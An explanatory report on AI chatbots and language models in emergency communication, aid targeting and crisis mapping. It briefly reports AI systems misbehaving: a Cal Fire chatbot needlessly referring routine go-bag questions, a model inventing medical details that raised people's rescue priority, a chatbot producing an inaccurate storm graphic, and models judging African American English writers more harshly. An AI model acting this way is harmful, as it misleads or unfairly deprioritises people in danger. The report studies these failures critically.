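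Inconsistent answers do extra harm because people compare them. Suppose a chatbot gives the right instruction 90% of the time, and its errors on two neighbors' questions are independent. The chance that exactly one neighbor gets the right answer is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If the neighbors then compare answers, even the one with the right answer has a new reason to hesitate.

A chatbot can refer too many questions elsewhere, or too few. One that refers every question will never give a wrong instruction, but it is useless, and it does harm if it sends everyone to 911. The Cal Fire chatbot too readily referred users who asked about go bags, even though the answer was on Cal Fire's own site. Testers should therefore count the questions a chatbot referred unnecessarily as well as those it answered but should have referred.

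The county has several Mill Roads, so the chatbot first has to ask which town. A good answer would then be: "At 10:00 p.m. the Millbrook County sheriff ordered everyone on Mill Road in Millbrook to leave now. Go uphill to the school on Church Street. If someone in your home can't leave without help, call 911." This gives a source, a time, a place and an action, and the last sentence is for the resident whose mother cannot climb stairs. Under a stricter test, it would also need to state the hazard and its consequences, though someone who has just asked about leaving probably knows about the river.

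### Chatbots with maps

To tell residents whether their address is in an evacuation zone, a program has to turn the address into a point on a map and check whether the point lies inside the zone. Some local governments have begun to connect chatbots to their geographic information systems, the databases that hold maps of roads, buildings and flood zones. *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) describes such tools in Washington, D.C., and in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix.

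Maricopa's chatbot, Mari, uses a retrieval tool for questions about text and mapping tools for questions about places. A resident can give an address once and ask several questions about it. The county tested 11,000 prompts before launching Mari in June 2026. Since then, an average of 706 people a month have used it, and they have asked more than 12,000 questions. About 14% of the questions were about property taxes, almost 8% were about pets (mostly whether the shelter had one to adopt), and 3% were about county jobs.

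None of these figures come from an emergency, when more people might ask questions in ten minutes than usually do in a month. Everyday use has an advantage, since residents who have asked Mari about something routine, such as a husky, will know where to find it in a flood. They may also give it their address. The county keeps conversations for about 13 months, limits who can read them and discourages people from entering sensitive details, but an answer about evacuation is of little use unless the question includes a location.

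Mari answers many map questions with what the county's staff call a "nearest neighbor" search, which measures the distance from an address to each point in a list, such as the county's libraries, and returns the closest ones. This works well for libraries, but in a flood the closest shelter may be full or across the river. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has designed a chatbot called CrisisChat to address this problem. It uses flood predictions and population data to estimate where people will go, then directs each user to a shelter based on its distance and expected crowding. It may therefore send the first hundred families from Mill Road to the school on Church Street and the next hundred to another shelter.

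This also makes consistency harder to judge. If the system correctly sends two neighbors to different shelters, they may still think one of the answers is a mistake. A brief explanation, such as "the school is nearly full," would probably prevent that.

### Warnings that models draft

Emergency managers also use language models to write the messages they send out. In October 2026, Florida and Alabama declared states of emergency because of a storm called Isaias, as *Hurricane Isaias approaches Gulf Coast, prompting evacuations* (FireRescue1, 2026) reports. It came ashore as a Category 3 hurricane. A county emergency manager in Alabama published an incorrect graphic, made with a chatbot, showing where the storm might threaten the coast with a "sting jet" of high winds. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) attributes this account to Laura Myers of the University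 of Alabama, who had heard it from a meteorologist.

Meteorologists mostly use "sting jet" for a narrow stream of damaging wind in certain storms outside the tropics, so the term alone might have made a forecaster suspicious. Myers explained that the manager wanted people in the county to focus on their risk. "It did what he wanted it to do," she said of the AI, but the result was not meteorologically accurate. An AI asked for a striking picture of a threat will generally produce one whether or not the threat exists, and a county without a meteorologist may have nobody who can tell whether the threat is real. The graphic also carried the county's authority, so people who checked would have found that it was official.

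Bittle reports that most emergency management agencies do not let staff use generative AI, but that Myers and most other experts think its use is already widespread in state and local offices. If staff ignore a ban, the agency loses the chance to agree with them on a check, such as calling the nearest National Weather Service office before publishing a forecast map.

Agencies have good reason to be interested in language models, because human alerts are often poor. Bittle notes that emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave things out. Companies now sell tools to help, such as an assistant launched by AlertMedia (2025) that the company says can draft, edit and translate notifications in seconds. Snair and colleagues find that emergency managers are often skeptical of AI at first but much more willing to use it after trying it, although they still worry about accuracy, context and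 cultural sensitivity. By trying a tool, managers can see how quickly it writes clean text, but they may not discover its flaws until a rare, serious emergency.

The largest test of drafting warnings so far is somewhat encouraging. To build the CrisiText dataset, Gonella and colleagues took descriptions of nearly 18,000 emergencies from FEMA's archive of public alerts and a database of terrorist attacks. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, split each description into a sequence of events and wrote a warning of up to 300 characters for each event. Its instructions included Sutton and Kuligowski's guidance on tone and FEMA's safety advice for that type of emergency. The model wrote more than 100,000 warnings across 13 types of emergency, plus about 300,000 deliberately flawed versions, with a bad tone, bad advice or both, so that other models could learn the difference.

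Two crisis communication experts reviewed 1,000 of the good messages. Five of them (0.5%) contained wrong advice, and another 38 needed small changes, such as "explosion" in place of "loud explosion". From this sample, the true rate of wrong advice could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 1.2%. Drafts with that error rate are a good starting point for an official who reads each one before sending it, but the rate is high for a system that sends warnings by itself.

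The conditions were easier than in a real emergency, because the model had a list of events it could treat as true, whereas an official has a radio, a map and several reports that contradict each other. The simplified version of the prompt that the researchers print asks for the place, the threat and the advice, but not for the source or the time by which people should act, so a draft could follow it and still lack two of the items on Sutton's list. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the dataset. For types of emergency that were not in its training data, the model depended heavily on having the official safety instructions in its prompt. A county that expects an unfamiliar type of emergency should therefore supply the instructions each time rather than rely on the model's training.

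### Warnings in several languages

Warnings in English do not reach everyone, so the University of Texas and the city of Austin set out to build a multilingual emergency chatbot. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* describes the research behind it. The team first surveyed residents who speak Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese or Korean about weather emergencies, government and AI. It had trouble recruiting participants, partly because some communities have less trust in institutions.

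In February 2025, researchers ran Facebook advertisements about preparing for emergencies, some made by people and some by AI, and compared the clicks, comments and likes they received. The AI versions made viewers more concerned, while the human versions made them feel safer. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, pointed out that people who feel safe may see no need to prepare. Viewers also often found the AI messages more credible.

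The advertisements were about preparing for emergencies, and people may respond differently during one. The finding on credibility is encouraging but also a reason for care, because a more believable message does more harm when it is wrong. The team repeatedly had difficulty translating messages into English and back, because the software handled regional variations and words with no English equivalent poorly.

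Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026), in *CrisiLangs*, trained a model to write warnings directly in the reader's language, to avoid having to translate them when they are sent. Four native speakers translated 1,000 of the expert-reviewed CrisiText messages from English into Italian, Bulgarian, German and Greek. They also changed the emergency number from 911 to 112, which a literal translation would get wrong and which matters more than most grammatical mistakes. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all five languages together.

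The fine-tuned model's drafts were closer to the human translations than the original model's in every language. On ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a reference text's wording a draft repeats in the same order, the average rose from 0.21 to 0.33 at the least random setting. A high score does not mean a warning is safe. If the reference is "Do not leave now", the draft "Leave now" scores 0.67 and "Stay where you are" scores 0. One native speaker per language also compared drafts that the fine-tuned model wrote for 50 events at different degrees of randomness. In every language, the speaker most often preferred less random wording. The speakers did not compare these drafts with human translations or the original model's drafts.

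In CrisiLangs, the Greek messages were also 23% longer than the English ones, averaging 331 characters compared with 269. At that rate, the ammonia alert would be about 400 characters in Greek, over the 360 that American phones can display. An official who translates it at the last minute would then have to shorten the text, possibly without being able to read it.

The CrisiLangs paper cites a 2026 test of machine translation and language models on crisis texts in 30 languages. Quality dropped substantially for languages with little training data and for translation out of English. Counties often have no interpreters for these languages. Florida already uses AI to translate and broadcast emergency messages through BEACON, which FireRescue1 describes enthusiastically. An error in a translated warning could mislead the people who depend on it, and those who speak only English may not notice.

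### Free answers or official text

The main argument for letting models answer questions and write warnings freely is that the alternatives work badly in a disaster. People wait twenty minutes on hold, alerts are hard to decipher, and many offices have one employee who speaks one language. A chatbot can answer thousands of people at once, which frees the phone lines for those who need rescue, and Cal Fire's chatbot works in 70 languages. In Domestic Preparedness, researchers also propose using chatbots to teach people about local hazards and how to prepare for them.

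The opposing argument is that the worst errors concern facts only an authority can supply, so a model should not compose sentences about them. Instead, it would work out what the person is asking, find the order or approved instruction that applies, and show that text with its source and time. The model can still choose the wrong text, such as "shelter indoors" when the order is to leave. But an agency can test how the model chooses among 112 protective action statements by using hundreds of wordings of each question, while nobody can test every sentence a model might write.

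The strongest objection to restricting a chatbot to official text is that the text may not exist yet. On the morning of the 2018 fire that destroyed much of Paradise, California, the flames reached the town at 7:44, and the county began sending evacuation warnings and orders at 7:57, according to Harvard's Ash Center (2026). Only about a third of residents had signed up for the alert system. During those thirteen minutes, a chatbot restricted to official orders would have had none to report. The reply "There are no evacuation orders for Paradise" would have been true but dangerous, like an early reply that nobody had confirmed the tsunami in Chile.

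But a chatbot can follow the restriction without giving that answer. An agency can write in advance what people should do when no order has come: "If you see flames or feel you are in danger, leave now. Do not wait for an order." This is advice rather than a warning, so it always applies, and the chatbot can include it in every answer about evacuation. If Cal Fire's chatbot had done this, its lack of information about current orders would have mattered much less.

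Official text can be hard to understand. A model that explains "initiate SIP protocols" as "go indoors and close the windows" helps the reader, but it could also leave out "do not attempt to evacuate". English-speaking readers are fairly safe if the official text stays on the screen above the explanation, because they can compare the two, but readers who need a translation cannot.

Agencies could do most of the translation before an emergency. At ten minutes per translation, human translators could put the 112 statements of the Warning Lexicon into 10 languages in less than 190 hours. Translating them into all 70 of Cal Fire's languages would take about 1,300 hours, which is too much for a county but very little for a state or FEMA. During an emergency, a model or an ordinary program would only have to choose the statement and insert the place and time.

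A language model can reasonably compose its own answers where a mistake would do little harm and the facts change slowly, as with packing a go bag, clearing brush around a house or finding the right form. A drafting tool can also write freely if an official who knows enough to catch errors reads the result before it goes out. The Alabama manager looked at the graphic before publishing it, so a second reader would have been useful only if that person knew about wind.

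Agencies cannot impose any of this on the chatbots that most people have on their phones. But they can publish each order in a form that software reads reliably, with the exact area and the times of issue and expiry, and publish cancellations the same way. The chatbot companies would then need to display the notice itself instead of a summary of web pages about it. Google's dedicated tsunami alert, which appeared after the complaints about its overviews, is a step in that direction.

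## Reported need, actual need and who gets aid

An agency can send an alert to every phone in Millbrook without knowing who owns them, but to send boats, drinking water or money, it has to know who needs them. Most of what it knows comes from people who got in touch, which creates reporting bias because many people in need never do. Some have no power or signal, some don't know which number to call, and some distrust the authorities. Someone bailing out a kitchen may have no time to post.

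### What a better filter cannot fix

Language models make it cheap to read every report, so it is tempting to think that an agency using one will know where the need is. Suppose a flood hits two districts:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Households in need | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of them that report it | 40% | 10% |
| Reports | 400 | 200 |
| Share of aid, if it follows reports | 67% | 33% |
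| Share of the need | 33% | 67% |

If aid is distributed in proportion to reports, district A gets two thirds of it, although two thirds of the households in need live in district B. On average, a household in need in A receives four times as much as one in B.

A filter with 90% recall finds 360 of the reports from A and 180 from B. A perfect filter finds 400 and 200. The split is the same, because the number of reports a filter finds in a district is

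reports found = N × q × r,

where N is the number of households in need, q is the share that report it and r is the filter's recall. A better model raises r. It has no effect on q, which depends on phone networks, languages and trust.

A poor model can widen the gap. Imran and colleagues found that models did worse on disasters in countries where English is not the native language. If the filter finds 90% of A's 400 reports but only 60% of B's 200, which are in another language, the counts become 360 and 120, and A's share of the aid rises to three quarters. A model that reads both languages equally well brings A's share back down to two thirds, but further improvements in reading won't lower it.

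The dispatcher who has the plea from Mill Road should still send the boat, even if other people who need help have not written. Reporting bias causes harm when people use reports to compare places, for example to decide how many boats to station in each district or where to set up a water point.

### The dispute over Haiti's text messages

Researchers argued over this kind of comparison after the earthquake in Haiti on January 12, 2010. Four days later, Haitians could text their location and needs to a free number, and volunteers put the messages on an online map. Corbane, Lemoine and Kauffmann (2012), in *Relationship between the spatial distribution of SMS messages reporting needs*, tested whether the messages came from the areas with the most damage. The study covered a square of Port-au-Prince nine kilometers on each side, with 1,645 mapped reports and 161,281 buildings. Volunteers had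 graded the buildings from aerial photographs and marked 33,796, about a fifth, as very heavily damaged or destroyed.

To compare the two sets of points, the researchers used a statistic called the cross-K function:

K(r) = (average number of damaged buildings within distance r of a report) / (damaged buildings per square kilometer)

If reports and damage are unrelated, K(r) is close to πr², the area of the circle. A larger value means that damaged buildings cluster around reports. Corbane and colleagues found significant clustering at distances between about 1 and 3 kilometers, but none below 1 kilometer. They concluded that text messages could give an early indication of the pattern of damage and help analysts choose which areas to examine first.

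Predicting damage from text messages was appealing because it was fast. Patrick Meier of Ushahidi, the organization behind the mapping software, noted in a 2010 iRevolutions blog post, *How Crowdsourced Data Can Predict Crisis Impact*, that the expert damage assessment took 600 people 66 days. He had seen the early results and wrote that texts could predict the damage "with surprisingly high accuracy".

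Ball, Klingner and Lum, who worked with Benetech, a nonprofit known for its statistics on human rights abuses, disagreed in *Crowdsourced data is not a substitute for real statistics* (2011). Lum rebuilt the data as closely as possible, with 1,651 messages and 33,153 damaged buildings, and accounted for where buildings had stood before the earthquake. The messages then added little or nothing to a prediction of where the damage was. Among areas with equally many buildings, those with more texts even had slightly less damage.

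*Issues with Crowdsourced Data Part 2*, a follow-up, attributed the original correlation between texts and building damage to confounding and compared it to the correlation between children's shoe sizes and reading skills, both of which increase with age. Suppose one neighborhood has 1,000 buildings and sends 50 texts, another has 100 buildings and sends 5, and a fifth of the buildings collapse in each. The number of texts is perfectly proportional to the number of collapsed buildings, but so is the total number of buildings on a street map. Neither shows whether the earthquake hit one neighborhood harder than the other.

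Meier replied in *An Open Letter to the Good People at Benetech* (iRevolutions, 2011) that good building maps are rare and that Haiti's had been slow and expensive to make, while texts arrive within days. He added that nobody had proposed replacing established methods with texts, and that a more complex "Tobit" model confirmed the positive link. Lum answered through a colleague that Tobit models suit continuous measurements, but these data were counts.

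Benetech had the stronger statistical argument. The journal received the paper by Corbane and colleagues in April 2011, a month after Benetech's posts, and the published version still leaves building density for later study. The paper's own results also show signs of the problem. Reports clustered around undamaged buildings too, though less strongly, and data simulated from the model did not reproduce the observed clustering. Even if the finding is correct, it is too coarse to guide a rescue team, because a circle with a radius of 2 kilometers covers about 15% of the study area.

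Meier is right about timing, because responders cannot use a building map on the fourth day if it has not been made yet. Benetech also agreed that the system had passed on individual pleas very well. Jim Fruchterman, its chief executive, wrote that they would no more ignore such messages than 911 calls.

Neither team measured need. Most of the messages asked for food, water or medical help, and both teams suspected that people had moved to safer places before texting. Hungry survivors gathered on a football field would need aid even though no buildings there were damaged. Finding out whether the texts reflected need would have required asking a sample of households what they lacked and whether they had sent a message. Ball and colleagues did identify places that the texts missed, such as the Saint Antoine neighborhood, which had serious damage but very few messages. They expected such gaps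 to be worse in violent conflicts, where the perpetrators try to stop people from reporting.

### Who posts

The strongest evidence that posts can track damage comes from Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Kryvasheyeu and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid assessment of disaster damage using social media activity*, compared 50 American metropolitan areas and found that Twitter activity per resident was strongly correlated with economic damage per resident. They report that the correlation held for a wide range of other disasters.

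Xiao, Huang and Wu (2015), in *Understanding social media data for disaster management*, studied the same hurricane within New York City and found nearly the opposite. A community's social and economic makeup predicted the number of tweets about the storm better than its population or damage did.

The two findings are compatible. Damage across 50 metropolitan areas ranges from almost none to catastrophic, which probably outweighs any differences in who uses Twitter. Damage varies less within one city, so differences in who has a phone, the time and the habit of posting matter more. Posts might therefore help a national agency choose between states but mislead a city choosing between neighborhoods.

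Both effects appear in data from Hurricane Harvey in 2017. In *Social and geographical disparities in Twitter use during Hurricane Harvey*, Zou, Lam and colleagues used a 1% sample of all tweets to calculate the share of tweets from each of 76 counties in Texas and Louisiana that mentioned the storm. During the response, this share was higher in counties with more rain and lower in counties with more mobile homes, more households headed by women and more homes without phone service. These four factors explained 48% of the variation between counties.

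An increase of one standard deviation in rainfall went with an increase of 0.59 standard deviations in the share of storm tweets, and the same increase in mobile homes went with a decrease of 0.36. As a rough comparison, a county with one standard deviation more mobile homes than a similar county would need about 0.6 standard deviations more rain to attract the same attention on Twitter.

The true gap may be wider, because Zou and colleagues left out the quietest counties, those with fewer than 50 tweets in the general sample, and because dividing by all tweets hides that some counties post less about everything. On the other hand, county data cannot show that mobile home residents were the ones who posted less, and a tweet containing the word "flood" may be a prayer, a joke or a news headline. These results show who talks about a storm, which is only a rough guide to who asks for help.

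Socially vulnerable communities can post less on social media even before a storm arrives. Wang, Lam and colleagues, in *Are vulnerable communities digitally left behind in social responses to natural disasters?*, counted tweets per resident in 628 eastern counties during the week before Sandy's landfall. Coastal counties, which faced the most danger, had more tweets per resident. Counties that scored high on an index of 14 measures of social vulnerability, including poverty, old age, limited English and lack of a car, had fewer. The data were thin, with 16,913 tweets, or about 27 per county.

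Surveys of tweets cannot show what happens to people missing from them. After Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in 2013, the media researcher Mirca Madianou spent a long period with survivors. Better-off survivors often used social media to their advantage during the recovery, while poorer ones gained little from it and recovered more slowly. Madianou called this widening of existing inequality a potential "second-order disaster".

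Most of these studies used data from a decade or more ago, when Twitter had different users and rules. But *Beyond What Is Visible* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in newer research. It cites work showing that disaster discussions on Twitter overrepresent white users and underrepresent Black and Hispanic users, and that older people face particular barriers to taking part.

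### Need, eligibility and priority

A complete list of needs would still not determine who gets aid, because that also depends on eligibility and priority. Need is what a household lacks. Eligibility is whether a program's rules allow it to help that household. Priority is the order in which an agency helps people when it cannot help everyone at once.

Suppose Millbrook County has a fund that pays owners to repair the homes they live in. A tenant who lost everything in a basement is in need but not eligible. The owner next door, who has damp carpets and plenty of savings, is eligible but hardly in need. Two other owners both have ruined ground floors, and the county pays the one with a newborn first.

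Each judgment needs a different check. A visitor can see whether a ground floor is ruined. Anyone with the facts and the written rules can work out whether a household is eligible, so a wrong decision can be corrected on appeal. Putting the baby first is a moral choice, and the county should make and publish such choices before the flood. A system that gives each household a single score combines these judgments, so a tenant with a low score would not know whether the county disbelieved the reported damage, applied a rule or put other people first.

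Researchers who study targeting usually measure two kinds of error. The exclusion error is the share of people who should get aid but do not, or 1 minus recall. The inclusion error is the share of recipients who should not have got aid, or 1 minus precision. Both depend on the definition of who should get aid, so a program whose rules leave out tenants can have no exclusion error by those rules and still miss every tenant who needs aid.

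### Finding people who have not asked

Agencies can look for need without waiting for reports, most directly by surveying a sample of households. After Hurricane Matthew hit southern Haiti in 2016, aid organizations could say what they had delivered but not who had received it. According to Amstat News (2017), they often dropped supplies at a school or other public building in the center of a commune, and people in the surrounding areas, 15 to 120 minutes away by car, had to find their own way to fetch them. The volunteer group Statistics without Borders therefore set out to learn through a survey whether only people living near the distribution site were getting the aid.

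Aerial and satellite images can cover a city before surveyors reach it, but damage assessments based on them can be inaccurate. Corbane and colleagues report that in Port-au-Prince, the damage grades volunteers gave to buildings in aerial photographs matched ground inspections only 61% of the time. Merging the lower grades raised agreement to 73%. After another Haitian earthquake in August 2021, the International Organization for Migration analyzed the town of Les Cayes. Its report *Haiti* (2021) notes that many damaged buildings there seemed intact on satellite images and that drone pictures helped to check them.

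Software doesn't remove these problems. *Efficacy of damage data integration* (Loos, Levitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that some satellite products show only how much a place changed between two images, and that the same value can mean different things in different earthquakes. Models built on past disasters also need adjusting to the current one. Images can't show that a family has run out of insulin or lost its income.

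Phone records can provide some of the information that images miss. *Improved Response to Disasters and Outbreaks by Tracking Population Movements* (Bengtsson, Lu and colleagues, 2011) used data from a mobile network to follow where people went after the 2010 Haiti earthquake. An agency with such data can send food to the places people have fled to, even if nobody there has asked for it.

Phone records can also stand in for information about income. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government of Togo wanted to send cash to its poorest citizens but had no register of who they were. Emily Aiken and colleagues used survey data to train a program to recognize patterns of phone use associated with poverty, then applied it to mobile subscribers. In a 2022 article in Nature, they compared this method with the geographic ones the government had considered, which favor people in poorer areas. The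 phone method reduced exclusion errors, in which eligible people are left out, by 4% to 21%. It would have made 9% to 35% more of these errors than a full register of households, which Togo did not have.

Those percentages are relative. If a geographic method missed 500 out of 1,000 poor households, the phone method would still miss between 395 and 480. That is an improvement, especially for a government that has to act within weeks, but people without a phone have no records to analyze, and they are likely to be among the poorest.

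GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, has used AI to target aid after American hurricanes. After Helene in 2024, it chose areas of North Carolina using a Google tool that combines estimates of storm damage with poverty data. It then offered $1,000 each to about 1,000 households through an app for managing food benefits. Nobody had to write a plea or compete with other people's posts. But using the app introduced another bias, because families who had no smartphone or had never signed up for food benefits could not receive the offer.

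Neither program depended on a language model. Both estimated need from data that people generate without asking for help. This lets them reach some households that don't request aid, but their estimate for any one household is uncertain. The tool in North Carolina could identify a poor area with many damaged roofs, but not which family there had already moved in with relatives.

### Models that rank requests and match supplies

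Language models could take over a different part of the work, which is putting requests in order. In *Large Language Model Pipelines for Crisis Intelligence*, De Silva built a system of this kind after Cyclone Ditwah, which killed more than 640 people in Sri Lanka in late 2025. The system reads each message and records the district, the type of request and its priority. It then scores each incident:

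score = 5 (base)
+ 2 if the person is over 60 or under 5
+ 3 if the request is for rescue
+ 1 if the person needs insulin or other medicine

A 70-year-old waiting for rescue scores 10. The rule is simple enough for anyone to check by hand, which is an advantage over a model that ranks requests for help by unstated criteria.

It also shows that a short formula can hide many choices. A healthy 61-year-old asking for rescue scores 10, while a 40-year-old who is at home and has run out of insulin scores 6. Ten people on a roof count the same as one person. The formula also favors people who supply the right details, so reporting bias affects even those who managed to send a message. The Mill Road family scores 8 if the resident writes "mom cant do stairs" and 10 if the message adds that she is 74.

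De Silva tested the system with a free model from Xiaomi on 50 invented messages and two complex scenarios. One experiment varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is. At the high setting, the model invented details that raised people's priority. It wrote that someone described in the source only as trapped had asthma, and that a hospital generator due to fail in two hours was already failing. If people are queuing for one boat, the invented asthma would delay rescue for everyone that person moves ahead of.

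De Silva reports that the model's priorities were consistent at a temperature of zero. But according to the paper's description of the method, the model answered each scenario only once at that setting, so the test can't show whether its answers repeat. Even if they do, they could still be wrong.

The system also planned a route for a single rescue boat at Ragama with three incidents to attend. Ja-Ela was 10 minutes away and Gampaha another 40 minutes beyond. The model compared going to the highest score first, going to the nearest place first, and planning the trip as a whole. When travel took more than an hour, the whole-trip plan scored 22% more points than the nearest-first plan. But three stops have only six possible orders, and an ordinary program can quickly try them all and be certain of the best. A language model is more useful for turning the messages into a list of stops. De Silva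 did not compare the model's plan with a dispatcher's, and the system has not yet had a live trial.

Matching requests with supplies has a similar weakness. The systems that Lei and colleagues describe pair each request with the offer closest to it in meaning. Suppose a company in Millbrook offers a generator, a campsite has posted "Need a generator", and a nursing home has posted "Oxygen machines off since six, spare batteries nearly gone." The offer's wording is closer to the campsite's request. A strong language model could infer that the nursing home needs power, and probably that its need is more urgent. But if the nursing home's phones were also dead, it couldn't post its request, and the campsite would get the generator however strong the model was.

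Eligibility is less explored. In Domestic Preparedness, Yeung and Clark-Ginsberg suggest that a relief worker could carry a chatbot that asks people plain questions to establish what they need and which programs they qualify for. They report no test of the idea. One clear advantage is that a relief worker at the door has already found the household, even if nobody there posted online. The chatbot could also help people who give up on long forms.

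The safest approach would be for the model to collect applicants' answers and an ordinary program to apply the rules. If a flood victim says "I stay at my cousin's," the model should ask whether that was true before the flood, since the answer may decide whether the person counts as a resident. The applicant should then see which rule led to the result.

Models may also treat people differently because of how they write. In a 2024 article in Nature, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English. The models assigned the writers of African American English less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical criminal cases, sentenced them to death more often. The study did not test disaster messages, and newer models may behave differently.

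An agency can run the same kind of test on its own system. It could have native speakers rewrite 200 pleas from past floods in the county's languages and dialects without changing the facts. If the Spanish versions rank ten places lower on average than the English ones, the model is ranking by language. The test takes a few days of translators' time and can be done before an emergency.

Neither De Silva's test nor the ones described earlier asked a model to rank real pleas and then compared the ranking with who turned out to be worst off. Such a check is expensive because researchers must visit the people at the bottom of the list as well as those at the top. Until they do, the claim that models can set priorities rests mainly on their ability to read messages, which is only part of the task.

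### Correcting for silence

An agency can treat silence as information. Suppose the river floods four villages of similar size to the same depth. Three of them send about 12 reports each and the fourth sends none. If the people there were reporting at the same rate as the others, and independently of each other, the probability of hearing nothing would be

e⁻¹² ≈ 0.000006,

or 6 in a million. Real reports come in clumps, because neighbors prompt each other, so the true probability is higher. Still, chance is a poor explanation. The villagers may have left, or they may not know the number, or the cell tower may be down. The phone company can answer the last question in minutes, and if the tower has failed, the village should move to the top of the list for a drone or a crew.

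This comparison would have picked out Saint Antoine in Port-au-Prince. It would also have helped after Cyclone Ditwah. De Silva writes that communications collapsed in districts such as Nuwara Eliya and Badulla, and many victims could not send any signal. A language model can help by reading and locating the reports that do arrive, but the comparison needs only a map, a population table and a flood forecast.

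Another correction is to divide reports by the reporting rate. For the two districts, this gives 400 / 0.4 = 1,000 and 200 / 0.1 = 2,000, which are the true needs. But nobody knows the rates during a flood. Suppose volunteers interview 100 households in need in district B and find that 10 of them had reported it. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, so the estimated need could range from about 1,100 to 4,100 households.

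It is better to estimate the need directly. If volunteers visit 100 of district B's 5,000 households at random, they should find about 40 in need, which puts the total between roughly 1,500 and 2,500. This range is much narrower, and the survey takes fewer visits, because finding 100 households in need would require about 250. At 15 minutes a visit, five teams could finish in five hours. The result would be good enough to show that B needs more aid than A, even if the posts suggest otherwise.

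A small sample of a few hundred careful inspections can also improve image-based estimates across a whole city. Loos and colleagues use a framework based on regression kriging, a statistical method that estimates how an imperfect source, such as a satellite map, relates to more reliable measurements. The method then uses the remaining errors at measured places to adjust the estimates for places nearby.

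Ma and colleagues studied 29 communities in California during the January 2025 wildfires and 29 in Florida during Hurricane Helene. Where a community had few posts, their model gave weight to posts from communities with similar incomes, housing and hazards. It also used data on how people moved around. Borrowing from similar communities helped most where posts were scarce. The model scored an F1 of 0.59 on the fires and 0.76 on the hurricane, but it estimated the sentiment of posts rather than need, and people without water can still post calm messages. Applying the method to need would require reliable figures on need in at least some of the communities, which again means visiting people.

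Indexes of social vulnerability are a cheaper way to estimate where people may have unreported needs, but they can be misleading. Yeung and Clark-Ginsberg give the example of Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017. Such indexes often treat speaking English as a second language as a sign of vulnerability, but most people on the island speak Spanish, and those who spoke only English were at a disadvantage.

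The remaining way to correct for the gap between reported and actual need is outreach. FEMA's door-to-door visits after Helene served people who might never have applied by themselves, but the visits stopped while the rumor about armed militia kept staff away. A language model could make outreach cheaper by translating what volunteers say at the door, or by texting every household in a district in the right language and sorting the replies.

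The households that don't reply matter most in this case. If the county texts all 5,000 households in district B and 3,000 answer, 2,000 are left to check. Ten teams would need about 50 hours to visit them all at 15 minutes each, so the teams should start with the lowest-lying streets and the areas around any failed cell tower.

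## Volunteer mapping and the work volunteers do

Teams searching for households that haven't replied need a street map, and someone has to read and translate the replies that do arrive. Since the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, digital volunteers have done much of this work through crisis maps, which are online maps where they place reports from a disaster. Most of the steps involve reading and sorting text, so a language model could take over at least some of them.

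### From a text message to a dot on the map

The earthquake knocked out Haiti's emergency line, but phone companies soon had 70% to 80% of the cell towers working again. Within 48 hours of having the idea, a group called Mission 4636 had set up the free text number 4636, and radio stations announced it. Anyone who texted the number got an automatic reply, "message received", in Haitian Creole, French and English. The organizers avoided promising help in the reply because they did not know how many requests anyone could answer.

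Each message then appeared in a web form, where a volunteer typed an English translation, picked a category such as "food shortage" or "collapsed structure", and clicked on a map to mark the place. If the sender used a nickname such as "Okap" for the city of Cap-Haïtien, the volunteer could ask about it in a chat room on the same page. The finished report went straight to responders, mainly the US military. By the organizers' count, about 2,000 volunteers and, later, paid workers in Haiti turned 80,000 messages into 45,000 separate, relevant reports. The median time from arrival to delivery was under five minutes. Translation took about half the work.

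The public map was a separate project. *The Virtual Field* (Lambert and Carlson, 2010) describes the Ushahidi Haiti Project, which students at Tufts University near Boston ran with Ushahidi's software. The students searched the web and social media for useful reports. According to The Communication Initiative, if a report named a place, they looked up its coordinates in Google Earth or OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers edit, and published the report on the public map. From the second week they also received Mission 4636's translations, corrected some of the places and categories, and mapped about 3,000 of the messages.

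Mission 4636 had asked the students to publish only the category and location of each message. The students hid the senders' phone numbers but published the text, which sometimes included names and numbers. More than a year later, a researcher interviewed 15 people whose messages were on the map, and only two had heard of it.

### Accuracy and use in Haiti

In *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project*, Morrow, Mock and colleagues (2011) estimated that volunteers had put 36% of the reports from the project's first two weeks in the wrong category. Researchers who later reread the messages found the main category wrong for half of them and the subcategory wrong for about 73%.

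Mission 4636's workers did better on the most serious messages. When several workers happened to process the same text message, they agreed 94% of the time on what counted as an emergency, excluding two badly defined categories. One of these was "response", which was meant for aid already under way but which workers often used for requests for food. GPT-4o made much the same mistake with the HumAID tweets. Mission 4636's organizers blamed their own instructions for not making the category clear, and an agency that writes instructions for a model can make the same error.

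Morrow and colleagues found little evidence that the public map had contributed to the response to texts sent to 4636. But they canceled their trip to Haiti for lack of time and money, so they never spoke to the people there who had sent messages or received help. The United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010), by two members of the mapping project, is more favorable. It reports that responders used the map to direct resources and that the volunteers found verifying and triaging reports hardest. The National Academy of Engineering's *Case Study* (2013) notes that little was done to check the reports or what relief workers did about them.

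It is hard to tell how much the map helped, because most reports reached responders by another route. In one case, a graphic designer in Montreal and a writer in France, both from the Haitian diaspora, processed reports of people in Grand-Goâve who needed urgent medical care. The reports went directly to responders, and US Marines saved two lives. The Marines then thanked the students in Boston, although the map had played no part, so counting thank-you notes would overstate how much the map helped.

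Responders also differed in how much information they could use. Slee (2010), in *Macrowikinomics 2*, quotes a skeptic who thought response teams in Haiti were already overwhelmed and more information was "only adding to the unread mail". Mission 4636 had trouble getting aid agencies at the airport to work with it. The US Coast Guard, however, asked for more messages. When the volunteers fell behind and skipped messages that looked irrelevant, the Coast Guard asked them to translate everything. It needed translations more than precise locations, because its staff tried to call the senders back.

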